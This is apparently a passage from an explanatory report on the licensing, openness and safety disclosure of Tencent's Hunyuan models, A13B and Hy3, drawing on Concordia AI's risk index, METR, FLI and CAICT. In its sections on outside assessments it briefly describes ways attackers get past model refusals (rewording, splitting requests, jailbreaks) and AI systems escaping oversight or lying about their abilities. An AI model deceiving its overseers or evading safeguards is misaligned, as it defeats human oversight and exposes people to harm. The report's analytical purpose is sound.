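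Tencent can act on a violation only if it learns of it. It could then ask a hosting site to remove an unauthorized version, or sue a company whose product visibly breaks the terms. If the company has no assets in Hong Kong, Tencent would usually need a court elsewhere to enforce a Hong Kong judgment. The agreement does not apply in the excluded places, so Tencent might have to rely on copyright there, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

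The license is therefore most likely to influence established companies and universities, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect. It would do little to stop an anonymous criminal who already risks prosecution for writing malware. Online services that run A13B have more control over misuse because they can monitor requests and close accounts. When people run their own copies, protection against severe misuse depends mainly on the model's refusals, and Tencent published no test of those.

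### Why the license is not open source

A13B is not open source by the usual definitions, although Tencent calls it "open-source" in both its model card and its code repository. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the main definition for software, does not allow a license to restrict business use or discriminate against groups of people. Tencent's license does both through its user threshold and territorial exclusion.

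For AI systems, the same organization requires that people can use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The acceptable use policy and the ban on improving other models do not meet that requirement. Developers must also provide the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A13B's technical report describes the data only in general terms.

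ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalog of software licenses, classifies Tencent's license for its image model as "Source-available". This means people can obtain and inspect the material, but only under restrictions that an open-source license would not allow. A13B's reported terms fit the same category.

### Hy3 and the move to Apache 2.0

Tencent released the final version of Hy3 under a different license, Apache 2.0, and dropped the geographic restrictions that had applied to the April preview, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*. Caixin's *Tencent Launches Final Hunyuan 3 Model With Free AI-Agent Feature* (2026) dates the launch to 6 July 2026.

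Apache 2.0 has no user threshold, no ban on training other models and no acceptable use policy. The start-up in Seoul could build its chatbot on Hy3, the US company would not have to ask permission, and the Brazilian researcher could train Qwen on Hy3's output. People who share the model still have to include the license, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. Tencent cannot revoke the copyright license for people who already have the model and follow the license's conditions.

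The move also leaves Hy3's license with no ban on malware, military use or getting around safeguards. Criminal law still applies, and such bans were hard to enforce against private users. The change may weaken protection more among companies that would have followed the rules, because they no longer have to pass the restrictions on to their customers.

Tencent does not appear to have extended the change to A13B. Two months after Hy3's launch, IntuitionLabs still listed A13B under the community license, with its territorial exclusion, user threshold and output restriction. That September, the news section of A13B's model card had no entries after the model's release in June 2025.

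## Outside assessments of Hunyuan's safety and disclosure

Tencent published no safety benchmark results for TurboS or A13B. The outside ranking it cites in *Hunyuan-TurboS* measures popularity. In May 2025, TurboS tied for seventh place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, with a score of 1,356 from 4,863 votes.

A visitor to the Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a famous brand cannot win on reputation. It then calculates scores so that the gap between two models predicts how often one will beat the other:

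P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%. If TurboS's opponents were about as strong as TurboS, chance alone could move a score based on 4,863 votes by roughly 10 points in either direction, so small gaps between neighboring models mean little.

The votes are an even weaker measure of safety, because they depend on what each visitor wanted. Someone who asks for working malware may well vote for the model that supplies it over the one that refuses. Most visitors ask for nothing dangerous, so their votes don't show how a model responds to dangerous requests. A false answer can also win if it sounds confident and the voter doesn't check it.

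### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, has tested Hunyuan models for dangerous abilities and safeguards. It launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a report for the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers models from 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological harm, chemical harm and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes effective human oversight.

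Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score. In biology, the capability tests include BioLP-Bench, which covers finding problems in laboratory procedures, and parts of LAB-Bench, which cover DNA cloning and reading DNA and protein sequences. Two safety tests, SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio, measure how often a model refuses harmful biological requests. Another safety test, StrongReject, uses 31 jailbreak methods. For loss of control, Concordia AI also tests honesty, since a dishonest model could mislead people about its abilities or actions.

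The platform combines the two scores into a risk index. Greater capability raises the index and better safeguards lower it.

Hunyuan's biological risk index rose steeply over the year before the report. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four risk areas, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined in cyber, biological and chemical risk.

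This is the most specific outside finding about Hunyuan's safety, but it describes a trend. Because a steep rise can start from a low level, the finding does not establish that Hunyuan ended the year above the peak that DeepSeek or Qwen had reached earlier. Tencent released T1, TurboS and A13B during that year, but Concordia AI stated the finding for the Hunyuan family as a whole, so the trend cannot be attributed to any one of them.

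Nor does the trend reveal whether Hunyuan became more capable or refused less. A simplified index, which is not Concordia AI's own formula, shows why:

risk = capability × (1 − refusal rate)

Suppose a model scores 50 for capability and refuses 60% of harmful requests. Its risk is 50 × 0.4 = 20. If its successor scores 70 and still refuses 60%, the risk rises to 28. It also rises to 28 if capability stays at 50 and the refusal rate drops to 44%. The same increase can therefore occur because the developer built a more knowledgeable model without strengthening its safeguards to match, or because it let the safeguards get worse.

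Concordia AI found that, across the developers it covered, reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Tencent was moving into reasoning models at the time, so growing capability is a plausible cause of Hunyuan's rise. But Hunyuan could be an exception to this pattern, and weaker refusals could have contributed.

The 2025 result is now dated, because Concordia AI has since updated the platform twice and the general findings have changed. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. On 19 July 2026, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 and announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Neither update's headline findings single out Tencent, so they can't be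 used to judge Hy3 or Hy4.

### Limits of the method

Any such index depends on how much weight it gives to safeguards. In the simplified example, both successors had a risk of 28, up 40% from 20. Suppose the formula instead counts refusals at half strength, on the grounds that determined users can get around them:

risk = capability × (1 − 0.5 × refusal rate)

The original model now scores 35. The more capable successor still scores 40% higher, at 49, but the successor with weaker refusals scores only 11% higher, at 39. A developer's trend can therefore look steep or mild depending on a choice unrelated to its models.

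How well protected a model looks also depends on the test. In the 2025 report, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of harmful biological requests on SciKnowEval, but only 15% did on SOSBench-Bio. These figures cover all the models together and don't include a separate refusal rate for Hunyuan.

A test with only harmful requests also cannot detect a model that is too cautious. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a biology benchmark that includes both harmful and safe requests, across three levels of risk.

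Real attackers keep trying after a refusal, by rewording the request, splitting it into innocent-looking pieces or using a jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Concordia AI's jailbreak tests cover part of this problem, but a fixed set of 31 methods will miss attacks that people invent later. A low refusal rate is still a bad sign, because it means that even people with no jailbreaking skill can get harmful answers.

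Results may also differ between a model on Tencent's servers and the same model on someone else's computer. A company that hosts a model can add filters that block certain keywords or detect harmful intent, and testers who use the hosted service measure the model and filters together. People who download A13B get only the model, so a good result from a hosted A13B would overstate the protection in a private copy. Tencent offers T1 and TurboS only as services, so the hosted result is the relevant one for them, though only for the version tested.

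### Safety policies and transparency indexes

METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks published frontier safety policies, in which developers set out how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. As of December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with such a policy. Neither Tencent nor any other Chinese company was among them.

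Nine of the twelve policies define capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's, for example, is the point at which a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Nine policies also state when the company would halt a release. That commitment matters most for a model like A13B, because Tencent cannot recall its weights.

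The closest Tencent document is its Responsible AI Principles, an undated page of five general commitments. Tencent says it manages risk throughout research, deployment and operation, partly by "setting safety red lines". It does not define the red lines, describe a test for them or promise to withhold a model that crosses one. Tencent may have more detailed internal rules, but the published principles are too general for outsiders to check whether a particular release followed them.

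The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, grades whole companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, covered eight, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China but not Tencent. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covered nine, probably the same eight plus the French developer Mistral, which would again leave Tencent out.

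Tencent's lack of a grade is not a bad grade, but the grading method gives some idea of how the company might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that seven reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, largely from public documents, with a survey to fill the gaps. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes little would probably do poorly unless it answered.

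The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* entry covers Hunyuan-7B-Instruct, one of the small models Tencent released in July 2025, rather than TurboS, T1 or A13B. The index credits Tencent with publishing training code, the weights of both the base and the finished model, and a model card with the "requisite detail". It found no preprint, peer-reviewed paper or datasheet (a document that describes the training data).

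Only some of this applies to A13B, which does have a technical report. The index measures openness, so a model card can meet its criteria without covering safety.

### Chinese rules and unpublished testing

Tencent may have done safety tests that it never published. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, writes in its AI safety governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), that companies must complete a security assessment and a filing before putting a generative AI service online in China. They must also label the service's output with both visible and hidden marks, according to the report.

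Yuanbao, the chatbot in which Tencent first offered T1-Preview, is a service of this kind, so Chinese authorities may hold unpublished assessments of the models behind it. A13B is a less certain case, because the duty CAICT describes applies to services, and posting weights for download is not obviously a service. A Chinese company that built a public chatbot on A13B would have to go through the process itself.

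An assessment of this kind could also cover some harms much more thoroughly than others. CAICT and an industry group, the AI Industry Alliance, run a voluntary benchmark meant to help companies follow the rules. It has more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods. Its original categories were content safety, data security and social ethics, and a 2025 revision added frontier risks. A model could do well on the original categories without anyone having measured how much it would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

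In December 2024 Tencent was one of the first 17 companies to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Signatories agreed to set up safety teams, have experts red-team models before each release or update, and take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". They also agreed to provide clear information about a model's capabilities and limitations, and to warn the public of potential risks, for example in model documentation or service agreements.

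Tencent released A13B six months later. The A13B technical report never mentions a red team, but Tencent may still have kept the promise on red-teaming, since the text does not require companies to publish the results. The promise on limitations is easier to check, and neither the report nor the model card has a section on limitations. The license's list of forbidden uses is not a substitute, even if Tencent could argue that it warns of risks, because users cannot learn from a ban on malware whether the model would write it.

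Opinions differ on how these commitments compare with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the two as closely matched. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) finds them similar on transparency and research, but finds more emphasis in the Seoul text on defining thresholds for critical risks. The Chinese text supports Concordia AI's reading, since it calls for "realistic safety risk baselines" but does not specify what should happen if a model fails to meet them.

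The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish their safety policies, which is the promise METR tracks. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company in the original group, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Concordia AI counted two more by early 2025, the start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI. Tencent had not signed, so it did not break a Seoul promise by publishing no such policy.

The Chinese commitments are not legally binding, but CAICT followed up on them. According to Concordia AI, it asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as their safety teams and evaluation datasets. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed a total of 43 practices, including red-teaming methods, risk baselines and emergency procedures. CAICT did not name the 18 companies in its report. It wrote that Tencent had set up a body to govern AI safety, but it also thanked Tencent for helping with the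 report, so its statement about Tencent is not fully independent evidence.

Also in July 2025, CAICT and several partners announced a broader version of the commitments, which added preventing frontier AI risks and international cooperation. CAICT planned to carry it out through further disclosures and through tests to verify what companies had done, according to Secrss (2025). If published, these tests would let outsiders compare Tencent's promises with the behavior of a named model.
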